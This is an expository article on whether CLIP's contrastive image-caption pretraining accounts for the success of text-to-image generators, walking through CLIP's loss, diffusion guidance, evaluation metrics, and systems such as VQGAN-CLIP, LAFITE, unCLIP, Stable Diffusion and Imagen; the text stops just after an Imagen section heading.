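# Does contrastive image-caption pretraining explain the success of text-to-image generation?

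## How CLIP is trained and where it can enter an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, is a pair of networks that measure how well an image and a caption match but cannot generate images.

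CLIP cannot generate images itself, but researchers often credit it with the success of systems that can. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) point to its contribution to "groundbreaking advancements in text-to-image generation". They also acknowledge that nobody understands well enough why contrastive learning, the method used to train CLIP, is so effective. To judge how much credit CLIP deserves, we first need to know how generators use it, because it can enter a generator at six points and does a different job at each.

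### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses a small version of CLIP whose image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. Its text encoder reads the caption as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and both encoders return 512 numbers. Because the two embeddings have the same number of values, one can compare an image with a caption directly using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

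Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image and text encoders on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. The encoders learned to match images with captions in batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The only supervision was which text had appeared with which image online.

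Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, $N$ for the number of pairs in the batch, and $\tau$ for a positive number, the temperature, that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss for choosing a caption, given an image, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

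The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. A mirror-image term covers the choice of an image, given a caption, and differs only in that the denominator runs over images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

CLIP's training loss is the mean of the two, which is why the literature calls it symmetric:

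$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\right)$$

Suppose a batch has two image-caption pairs, and one image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with the other. With a temperature of 0.1, dividing by the temperature gives 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88, and the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the second image and the reverse direction show the same similarities, the full symmetric loss is also 0.13. Giving both captions equal probability would produce a loss of 0.69. These similarities are realistic, though 0.30 may look low for a good match. Hessel and colleagues observed cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4.

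The example uses a higher temperature than CLIP does. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, with a floor of 0.01. A low temperature is useful in a batch of realistic size. If the right caption still has a similarity of 0.30 and all 32,767 wrong ones have 0.10, a temperature of 0.1 gives the right caption a probability of only about 0.0002, because the small contributions from thousands of wrong captions add up to far more than the contribution from the right one. At a temperature of 0.01, its probability is above 0.9999.

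This loss depends only on differences between similarities, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The encoders therefore reach a low loss once they can tell the right caption from the other captions in the batch, and a detail that never helps them do so doesn't lower the loss. Daunhawer and colleagues, following earlier work, interpret the numerator as drawing matching embeddings together and the denominator as spreading embeddings out. Without the spreading, both encoders could succeed trivially by giving every input the same vector.

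### How a diffusion model learns to follow a prompt

CLIP has no component that produces pixels, so a generator needs a training objective of its own. In a diffusion model, training begins with an image $x_0$ and its caption $c$. The procedure picks a noise level $t$ at random, mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$ to get a degraded version $x_t$, and has a network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict the noise. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, which presents an early text-conditional diffusion model from OpenAI, use the mean squared error of that prediction. With the caption written out as an input, the loss is

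$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c),\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies the network, removing a little of the predicted noise each time.

The caption gives the network extra information for predicting the noise. Under heavy noise, a brown blur might be a dog or a loaf of bread, and a network that has learned to use the word "corgi" will predict the noise better than one that ignores it. The denoising loss, which doesn't involve CLIP, is therefore enough to reward the generator for learning what the things described in captions look like.

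A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, usually one per token. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) feeds these vectors to the generator through cross-attention. For each location in the emerging image, the model computes weights over the text vectors and passes their weighted average to that location. The paper's models also denoise a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels, which saves computation. According to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), most leading systems are now diffusion transformers, which are networks built from attention layers, and train by flow matching. In flow matching, a close relative of noise prediction, the network learns the direction that leads from noise to image. These systems still use attention to bring in the text, some through cross-attention and others by joining text and image tokens into one sequence.

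The text encoder can be trained along with the generator, as GLIDE's text transformer of about 1.2 billion parameters was, or it can be a separately pretrained network that stays frozen, such as CLIP. CLIP's contrastive loss compares one pooled vector per caption, so it shapes the vectors of individual tokens only indirectly. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that Stable Diffusion 3 receives both kinds of vector from CLIP, whereas FLUX.1 takes only the pooled vector from CLIP and gets its token vectors from T5, a language model.

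Almost every modern system adds classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the procedure replaces the caption with an empty one some of the time (for 20% of captions in GLIDE's case), so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During sampling, one computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

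$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$.) At $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. If the network predicts 0.2 for some value without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 3 triples the difference and gives 0.5. Zeng and colleagues used a scale of 12.

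By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions is proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x_t)$, the log-probability that caption $c$ belongs to the noisy image $x_t$. Guidance therefore favours images from which one could guess the prompt, using the generator's own estimate of how well image and text match. Ho and Salimans caution that this holds exactly only for perfect predictions; for a real network, the difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. Guidance also makes the samples for a given prompt less diverse. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, judged the technique "probably the main driver" of that spring's leap in image quality. Guidance is thus a rival explanation for the success credited to CLIP, and a comparison of text encoders that lets the guidance scale vary freely will not separate the two effects.

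### FID and CLIP score

Much of the evidence comes in two automatic measures. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is due to Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones (50,000 in the original paper) through Inception, a network that learned to classify photographs, and records the features it computes just before its answer. With $m_r, C_r$ as the mean and covariance of the features of the real images and $m_g, C_g$ as those of the generated ones,

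$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0. Heusel and colleagues checked that the distance rises steadily as one blurs images, adds noise or pastes black rectangles over them. But the formula doesn't use the prompts, so randomly shuffling the generated images among the captions would not change the FID. It can therefore show that the images look right as a collection, but not that any of them depicts what its prompt describes.

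CLIP score is meant to fill that gap. For an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $u$, Hessel and colleagues define it as

$$\text{CLIP score} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(u,v),\,0)$$

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the usual range of cosines towards the interval from 0 to 1. The matched pair in the worked example would score 0.75 and the mismatched one 0.25. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that some researchers leave the factor out, so the same quality of match may appear as about 0.75 in one paper and about 0.3 in another. Hessel and colleagues devised CLIP score to judge machine-written captions for real photographs. On one standard set of expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgement was 51.2 out of a maximum of 100, slightly ahead of the best earlier measure, which scored 50.1 and needed human-written captions for comparison. A variant of CLIP score that also uses such captions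 reached 53.0. People who build generators use the plain CLIP score to judge images against a fixed text instead.

### Six places where CLIP can enter

- CLIP can rank finished images: DALL-E, OpenAI's generator of 2021, drew 512 candidates per caption for its published samples and had CLIP pick the best match, according to *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021).
- CLIP can steer sampling: in the method that Nichol and colleagues call CLIP guidance, each denoising step also moves the unfinished image in the direction that raises its CLIP similarity to the prompt.
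- CLIP can encode the prompt: Stable Diffusion typically feeds the output of a pretrained CLIP text encoder to its cross-attention layers, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes.
- CLIP can serve as an intermediate image representation: in unCLIP, the design behind DALL-E 2, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, generate a CLIP image embedding from the caption and then an image from that embedding.
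- CLIP can filter training data: the team behind LAION-5B, a huge public collection of image-text pairs from the web, removed English pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, according to *LAION-5B* (2022).
- CLIP can score results, by way of the CLIP score.

CLIP is a working part of the generator only when it encodes the prompt or provides the intermediate representation. Ranking and steering use CLIP only at sampling time, so it can be removed. Filtering with CLIP determines which image-caption pairs the generator is trained on, so CLIP may contribute a good deal to a generator that contains none of its weights.

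### What "explains" can mean

The claim that CLIP explains the success of image generation can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one often does little to support another.

The claim may be about history, that the builders of the early systems used CLIP and that the field would have developed differently or more slowly without it. We can largely settle this from what they published and when. It would remain true even if another encoder would have worked just as well.

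A much stronger claim is that CLIP was necessary, meaning that no generator could reach comparable quality without it. A single good counterexample would refute this, but it is hard to decide what counts as one, because a system that does not contain CLIP may have been trained on data selected using CLIP.

The claim could instead mean that CLIP works better than the alternatives when all else is equal. Testing this requires experiments that change the encoder but keep the generator, data, training budget and guidance fixed. Few such experiments exist, and neither history nor a single counterexample tests the claim. Zeng and colleagues complain that leading models combine many decisions about architecture and data, so outsiders can't trace an improvement to any one of them.

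Explanation can also mean a theory of why contrastive training works. Identifiability theorems, which guarantee that training recovers hidden factors behind the data, are an example. Such a theorem could be correct even if image generators didn't need CLIP, because a different objective might recover the same factors. CLIP could also be the best encoder available without any theory that explains why.

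Daunhawer and colleagues show how easily these claims are confused when they cite four papers as examples of advances to which CLIP contributed. In DALL-E, CLIP ranked finished samples. In unCLIP, a CLIP embedding represented the image's content. The latent diffusion model was trained with its own text transformer, and Imagen, Google's 2022 system, is best known for encoding prompts with T5. The historical credit is fair for some of these systems and doubtful for others, and it introduces theorems that address a different question.

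### Three views

Researchers give three competing accounts of where image generators get the link between words and images, and they do not always mean the same thing by "explains."

The first explanation credits contrastive pretraining. On this view, CLIP learned what words look like from captioned images, and the generator only had to learn to turn CLIP's embeddings into pictures. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) argues for a CLIP-style encoder on the grounds that CLIP and the generator both train on image-text pairs. The title of *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) credits CLIP with the model's human-like semantic representations.

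Others hold that language-model pretraining supplies the link better, because text without pictures is far more plentiful than captioned images and teaches a network more about how sentences work. The Imagen paper argued this in 2022. In the controlled comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the T5Gemma encoders, which are derived from language models, outperformed the CLIP-style encoder FG-CLIP 2.

The remaining view is that the generator itself learns the link between words and images by denoising its captioned training images, and needs rather little from any text encoder. Spingarn and colleagues support this view with an experiment in which three recent generators performed about as well as usual when the text vectors encoded only the prompt's words and their order.

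## The view that CLIP supplied the link between words and images

The best evidence for this view comes from image generators trained without captions. Such a generator turns random numbers into pictures and has no input for text. In 2021, programmers got several of them to follow written prompts by adding CLIP. Since CLIP was the only component trained on captions, any connection these systems made between words and images must have come from it.

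### Steering generators that take no text

OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights on 5 January 2021. According to *Alien Dreams*, Charlie Snell's 2021 history of the art scene around CLIP, people outside the company worked out within a day that it could serve as a "natural language steering wheel" for existing generators. Within a couple of weeks, Ryan Murdock had released The Big Sleep, which combined CLIP with BigGAN. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained in competition with a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. BigGAN makes each image from a list of numbers called the latent vector, and The Big Sleep searches for the latent vector whose image has the highest CLIP similarity to the prompt.

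That spring, Murdock and Katherine Crowson each applied the idea to a newer generator, VQGAN. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the procedure. The program starts from a random image, which VQGAN stores as a latent vector $z$. VQGAN decodes $z$ into a picture, and the program makes many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping and distorting it and adding noise. CLIP then embeds the copies and the prompt. With $G$ for the generator, $A_k$ for the $k$-th of $K$ alterations, $f$ and $g$ for CLIP's image and text encoders, $c$ for the prompt and $d$ for the angle between two embeddings, the loss is in essence

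$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(f(A_k(G(z))),\,g(c)\big)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

The first term falls as the picture matches the prompt more closely. The second keeps the $N$ numbers in $z$ small, which reduces unwanted textures, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. The program uses calculus to find how to change each number in $z$ to lower the loss, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats the process. The paper's experiments used 400 of these steps. The weights of VQGAN and CLIP do not change.

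Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well images matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, a public imitation of DALL-E averaged 2.7, and GLIDE averaged 2.3 with classifier-free guidance and 3.3 with CLIP guidance. The rivals had one advantage, since the team showed the best of five images from each of them but VQGAN-CLIP's first attempt. However, the team also chose the prompts, and it had to use the small GLIDE models that OpenAI had released, which were trained on filtered data. The ratings show that CLIP plus a generator trained without captions could beat small text-to-image models, but they don't show how it would have compared with full-size ones. Snell thought the early CLIP art was less precise and lower in quality than OpenAI's published DALL-E samples.

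Two details make it especially clear that the knowledge of words was in CLIP. Users found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt gave much more realistic pictures. Unreal Engine is a program for making video games, and VQGAN had no way to associate the phrase with anything. Snell attributes the effect to CLIP's training data, which probably contained many game images with such captions. Crowson and colleagues also generated six images from prompts that named only a painter, and ran them through Google's reverse image search. Each time, the most similar image was a real painting by that artist. This check matters because it did not use CLIP to evaluate the images, and a program that maximises CLIP similarity will naturally score well on a test that uses CLIP.

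Diffusion models permit a more direct form of steering. At each step, a diffusion model without text input draws a slightly less noisy image from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta(x_t)$. CLIP guidance moves the mean. In the notation of Nichol and colleagues, but with a generator that receives no caption,

$$\hat{\mu} = \mu_\theta(x_t) + s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

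The dot product $f(x_t)\cdot g(c)$ is the CLIP similarity of the unfinished image and the prompt. Its gradient is the direction of change in pixel values that raises the similarity fastest, and $s$ scales the resulting shift in the mean. The covariance makes the shift larger where the generator's prediction is more uncertain. Suppose the mean for one pixel is 0.50 with a variance of 0.01, and the similarity rises at a rate of 0.4 as that pixel gets brighter. A scale of 15 then moves the mean by 15 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.06, to 0.56.

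The prompt $c$ appears only in the last term. Without that term, the formula describes a generator that produces arbitrary images, so only CLIP makes the result fit the prompt. The formula adapts classifier guidance, in which the last term contains the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_t)$, the log-probability that a classifier gives to a category label $y$. CLIP guidance replaces that log-probability with the similarity. CLIP therefore acts as a classifier that accepts any sentence as a label, a far wider range of labels than any earlier image classifier accepted.

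One practical difficulty is that OpenAI trained the public CLIP on clean images, whereas most of the images in a diffusion run are noisy. *Composite Diffusion* (2023) describes a common remedy: use the generator's noise prediction to estimate the finished image, and have CLIP score the estimate. Nichol and colleagues instead trained a CLIP on noisy images. They used it to steer a diffusion model that had learned only the category labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they fed the model a new random label at every step, so that the labels could not convey the prompt. By their own inspection, the pictures were as good as or better than those from Crowson's popular program, which relied on the public CLIP and several extra losses. (For GLIDE itself, which does take text, their raters preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance.)

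### What CLIP needs from the generator

Steering works because the generator limits the search to images that look more or less real. Ganz and Elad (2024) show in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* that the gradient of an ordinary CLIP with respect to the pixels mostly looks like meaningless static, which is why VQGAN-CLIP has to average over so many altered copies. Without that limit, the search can end in meaningless images that CLIP scores highly. In their test, images of pure noise had an average similarity of 0.20 to a set of prompts. Changing each colour value by no more than 2 parts in 255 raised the average to 0.30, the same as for photographs that a good image editor had altered to fit those prompts.

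Ganz and Elad then retrained CLIP's image encoder for 20,000 steps without changing the text encoder. The training lowered the similarity of images produced by the model's own gradients, and made the encoder resistant to the kind of tiny changes just described. The resulting model produces a picture from random pixels in 50 gradient steps, without a separate generator. On captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, its largest version had an FID of 23.4, against 27.5 for DALL-E. A mid-sized version scored 26.7, while a model of the same size trained only to resist tiny changes scored 82.0.

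This result supports giving CLIP only part of the credit. The original text encoder was evidently good enough to generate from, but the image encoder needed further training on captioned images before it could be used without a generator, and some of the final model's ability may come from that training. Ordinary CLIP can be used to pick which of two real photographs fits a caption, but it is unreliable for detecting whether an image is a photograph at all. The generator is what makes the output look like a photograph.

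### LAFITE, a generator trained without captions

Steering is slow. On the same graphics card, VQGAN-CLIP took about three minutes per image, while GLIDE's small public version took ten seconds. *LAFITE* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed how to build CLIP's knowledge into a generator during training, again without captions. If CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, one can train a generator on picture embeddings and later feed it caption embeddings.

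LAFITE is a GAN. For each training image $x$, the procedure computes the CLIP image embedding $f(x)$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get an imitation of a caption's embedding:

$$h' = \frac{\tilde{h}}{\lVert \tilde{h} \rVert}, \qquad \tilde{h} = f(x) + \xi\,\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert}$$

The number $\xi$ sets the size of the noise relative to the embedding. The generator learns to produce realistic images that fit $h'$. The noise keeps it from depending on the exact image embedding, which will always differ somewhat from the embedding of a real caption. To make an image from a prompt, the user replaces $h'$ with the prompt's text embedding $g(c)$, a kind of input the generator was never trained on.

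LAFITE reached an FID of 18.04 on MS-COCO without training on captions. Zhou and colleagues also tried training the generator on captions written by a captioning program. The best FID from this method was 47.21, even though the program had learned from MS-COCO's captions. FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so semantic object accuracy is more informative here. It uses an object detector to check whether the things a caption names appear in the picture. LAFITE without captions scored 36.8%. DM-GAN, an earlier generator trained on the captions, scored 33.4%, and the better XMC-GAN scored 50.9%. LAFITE reached 59.5% and an FID of 8.62 when it trained on the captions, so CLIP's image embeddings were a usable but clearly inferior substitute for text.

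The same paper contains an early comparison of text encoders. Zhou and colleagues trained versions of LAFITE on captioned images, each with a different frozen text encoder, and this time did not use CLIP's image encoder in training.

| Text encoder | FID (lower is better) | Semantic object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 16.21 | 47.7% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 29.55 | 11.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 35.77 | 7.7% |

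RoBERTa is a language model that learned from text alone. The gap is very large and shows that CLIP is the better choice for LAFITE's design. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because LAFITE compresses the whole caption into one vector. CLIP is trained to produce such a vector, while RoBERTa is trained to predict individual words. A generator that receives one vector per word would be a fairer test.

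"Without captions" also needs qualification because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, CLIP was itself trained on captioned images. LAFITE therefore still depends on captions indirectly. LAFITE's training also uses CLIP's image encoder to check whether each generated picture fits its embedding. When the team removed this check and a related loss, the FID rose from 18.04 to 33.03. Neither point weakens the case for CLIP, because both are ways in which CLIP was responsible for the result.

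### unCLIP

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, gave CLIP its most prominent role yet. Its design, unCLIP, first generates a CLIP image embedding and then a picture to go with it. Ramesh and colleagues justify the two stages with a short derivation. Let $y$ be the caption, $x$ the image and $z$ the image's CLIP embedding. Then

$$P(x \mid y) = P(x, z \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

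The first equality holds because the image fully determines its embedding, so including $z$ adds no information. The second is the chain rule of probability. One can therefore draw an image for a caption by drawing an embedding from the prior, $P(z \mid y)$, and then an image from the decoder, $P(x \mid z, y)$. If both were perfect, this would be equivalent to drawing the image directly.

The prior is itself a diffusion model, but it removes noise from an embedding instead of an image. It is a transformer with about a billion parameters. Its input is a sequence that contains the encoded caption, CLIP's text embedding of the caption, the noise level and the noisy image embedding $z^{(t)}$, and it predicts the clean embedding:

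$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,z^{(t)}}\left[\lVert f_\theta(z^{(t)}, t, y) - z\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the prior network. When sampling, unCLIP draws two image embeddings and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the text embedding. Ramesh and colleagues also built a prior that predicts the embedding piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, but the diffusion prior did better with less computation.

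The decoder is a diffusion model with GLIDE's architecture and 3.5 billion parameters. It receives the image embedding both as an addition to the noise-level signal and as four extra tokens alongside the caption's tokens. Training blanks out the CLIP embedding 10% of the time and the caption 50% of the time, which makes classifier-free guidance possible. The decoder produces a 64-by-64-pixel image, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side.

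The design allows a kind of editing that is hard to explain unless words and images really do share a space. Suppose we have a photograph of a lion and want a cub. We take CLIP's text embeddings of "a photo of lion cub" and "a photo of an adult lion", subtract the second from the first, and scale the result to length one. Call it $z_d$. We then rotate the photograph's image embedding $z$ some way towards $z_d$:

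$$z_\theta = \frac{\sin((1-\theta)\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,z + \frac{\sin(\theta\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,z_d$$

$\Omega$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $\theta$ rises from 0 to between 0.25 and 0.50. Ramesh and colleagues decode each $z_\theta$ from the same starting noise, chosen so that $\theta = 0$ reproduces the photograph. The lion gradually becomes a cub. The same method turns a Victorian house into a modern one and a winter landscape into an autumn one. The direction comes entirely from text embeddings, but during training the decoder received CLIP embeddings only of images. If the two encoders had only been good at separate tasks, moving an image embedding in a direction taken from text would have had no predictable effect.

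### Why the text embedding is not enough

The prior seems redundant at first because CLIP's training makes matching text and image embeddings similar, which suggests that the decoder could use the text embedding directly.

One reason is that many images fit one caption. "A dog on a beach" is true of a terrier at noon and of a greyhound at dusk, but the two pictures have different embeddings. The caption's embedding has to be similar to both, so it can't coincide with either. If the two image embeddings are 60 degrees apart, a text embedding halfway between them is 30 degrees from each and has a cosine of 0.87 with both, yet it may not be the embedding of any actual picture. A prior generates one image embedding that fits the caption, and a different one each time it runs.

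The other reason is that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in completely separate regions of the space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found this separation and named it the modality gap. Even a well-matched image and caption typically have a cosine of only about 0.3, or an angle of about 73 degrees.

The contrastive loss allows a gap between image and text embeddings because a model can match images with captions perfectly well even when a single coordinate separates every image from every text. Suppose that coordinate is 0.6 in every image embedding and −0.6 in every text embedding. If an image and a caption agree perfectly in all the other coordinates, their cosine is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Mismatched pairs have the same −0.36 in their cosines, and this term cancels because the loss depends only on differences between similarities. The factor of 0.64 shrinks those differences, but a lower temperature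 makes up for that.

Researchers still disagree about why the gap arises. *Mind the Gap* points to the networks' initial weights. Each layer tends to reduce the angles between vectors, so an encoder with random weights maps everything into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without this and other suspected causes, and there was still a gap after training. The paper therefore attributes the gap to contrastive training and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap". *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews further experiments in which neither the initial weights nor the difference between the data types accounted for the gap. In that work, adding a loss term that draws matching pairs together and spreads embeddings evenly reduced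 the gap and improved image classification.

According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), most of the gap between image and text embeddings is the difference between their averages, and the rest comes from information that only one of the two kinds of input carries. Most attempts to close the gap by shifting the averages have made CLIP worse at relating images to texts. Adding a fixed offset to a text embedding also can't turn it into the embedding of one particular image, because many images fit the same caption.

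The gap also helps explain LAFITE's shortfall. *Lafite2* (2022) compared LAFITE's imitation text embeddings with real ones and found that the real ones occupy a very small region, while the imitations spread over a much larger one. LAFITE therefore trained on inputs that did not much resemble the prompts it would later receive.

### How much the prior adds

Ramesh and colleagues measured the benefit of the prior with small models. They compared a small unCLIP system with a decoder of the same kind trained on CLIP text embeddings, and with the unCLIP decoder given text embeddings without any training on them. They tested each at a range of guidance scales.

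| What the decoder receives | FID |
|---|---|
| An image embedding from the prior | 7.99 |
| A text embedding, after training on text embeddings | 9.16 |
| A text embedding, without such training | 16.55 |

When raters compared the first two directly, they preferred the version with the prior 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% of the time for caption match. Both figures have a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, so the preference for photorealism is real but modest, and the preference for caption match is at the edge of what chance could produce.

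In this experiment, OpenAI tested the simpler design, in which a decoder trains on text embeddings. People sometimes object that it never did, and the objection has some force for large models, since these figures don't show whether the prior would keep its advantage at 3.5 billion parameters.

The score of 16.55 is by far the worst of the three, as expected from the modality gap. But the decoder still produced reasonable pictures from a kind of embedding it hadn't seen in training, which means CLIP had already aligned the two encoders fairly well. It is hard to say how well, because unCLIP's decoder can also receive the caption as ordinary text, and it did so for the paper's sample images of this setup.

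That second route for text exists in both parts of unCLIP, which makes it harder to tell how much CLIP contributed. The decoder has its own text transformer, and the prior reads the caption's words as well as CLIP's embedding of them. OpenAI trained the decoder and the prior on about 250 million captioned images, so unCLIP had ample opportunity to learn connections between words and images that were not in CLIP. Comparing unCLIP with a similar system that lacks CLIP's embeddings is therefore a better way to judge CLIP's contribution than looking at unCLIP's quality alone.

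### unCLIP against GLIDE

GLIDE comes close to being such a system. It has the same architecture as unCLIP's decoder and was trained on the same 250 million images, but its text encoder was trained from scratch along with the generator. Ramesh and colleagues tuned the sampling settings of both systems, then showed raters 1,000 pairs for each question. Raters preferred unCLIP 48.9% of the time for photorealism, which is a tie given the margin of about three points. They preferred it 45.3% of the time for matching the caption, so GLIDE was slightly but clearly better on that measure. For diversity, where raters compared two grids of images for the same caption, they preferred unCLIP 70.5% of the time. unCLIP also had a lower FID on MS-COCO, 10.39 against 12.24.

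This result fits poorly with the view that CLIP supplied the link between words and images. On that view, the system with CLIP's embeddings should follow prompts better, but it followed them a little worse. Ramesh and colleagues found that unCLIP was more likely than GLIDE to mix up which object has which colour. CLIP did improve variety, and they give a plausible explanation. Stronger classifier-free guidance makes GLIDE's images for a prompt converge on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. In unCLIP, the prior fixes these things in the image embedding before the decoder begins, and each new draw from the prior gives a new composition. Guidance on the decoder then improves the picture without changing its content.

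With its guidance scale lowered to 2.0, GLIDE roughly equalled unCLIP in photorealism and caption match, but its images were still less diverse. unCLIP's advantage in diversity seems to come from generating a summary of the image first. This explanation does not require the summary to come from a contrastively trained encoder, and some later systems generate image features of other kinds.

A defender of the view can reply that GLIDE is an unusually demanding comparison. Its text encoder was large and expensive to train, and CLIP came close to it with a single vector that was available in advance. A good existing text encoder was very useful to anyone who could not afford to train one like GLIDE's, and the builders of open models were roughly in this position.

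### Stable Diffusion and SDXL

Stable Diffusion, an influential open image generator, takes its text vectors from a frozen CLIP-style encoder. SDXL, its larger 2023 successor, uses two such encoders. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) describe how the versions differ and report which version's images users preferred.

| Version | Text encoder | Numbers per token | Parameters of the denoising network | Share of votes |
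|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | 768 | 860 million | 7.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 1,024 | 865 million | 6.7% |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 2,048 | 2.6 billion | 36.9% |

(The remaining 48.4% went to SDXL with an additional model that refines its images.) OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and the names after it indicate the size of the model. For each token of the prompt, SDXL concatenates the vectors from the next-to-last layers of its two encoders and passes the result to the denoising network through cross-attention. The network also receives OpenCLIP's pooled embedding of the whole prompt.

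Podell and colleagues say they chose the new encoder because it is "more powerful", but they report no comparison with a language model and don't explain why the first Stable Diffusion used CLIP. The votes don't show how much the second encoder contributed to SDXL's success, because SDXL also has a denoising network three times as large and several new training methods. Version 2.1 has a larger text encoder than 1.5 and a denoising network of almost the same size. Users liked it no better, but other differences between the two versions could have hidden a benefit from the larger encoder.

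Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP less than unCLIP or the steered generators do. It leaves out CLIP's image encoder, and its cross-attention uses the vectors of individual tokens, which contrastive training shapes only indirectly. The denoising network has to learn from captioned images which token vectors go with which shapes and colours, as it would with any other text encoder. CLIP may still have made this easier, since training against images could have placed the text vectors of similar-looking things close together. But Podell and colleagues name its contrastive loss as a possible reason why SDXL, when asked for a penguin with a blue hat and red gloves, produced one with a red hat and blue gloves.

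## The view that language-model pretraining does the job better

LAFITE did far worse with the language model RoBERTa than with CLIP, but it could take only one vector per caption. In May 2022, a month after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, Google presented Imagen, a generator that gets one vector per token from a language model and contains no CLIP model. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and reports the "key discovery" that models trained only on text are "surprisingly effective" at encoding prompts.

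The surprise is understandable because a network that has never processed an image seems a poor source of instructions for drawing one. Saharia and colleagues granted that training on captioned images might give text vectors more visual meaning, but models trained only on text had grown much larger. Google's biggest language model at the time had 540 billion parameters, while the text encoder of CoCa, a large image-text model, had about one billion.

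### Imagen and its language model

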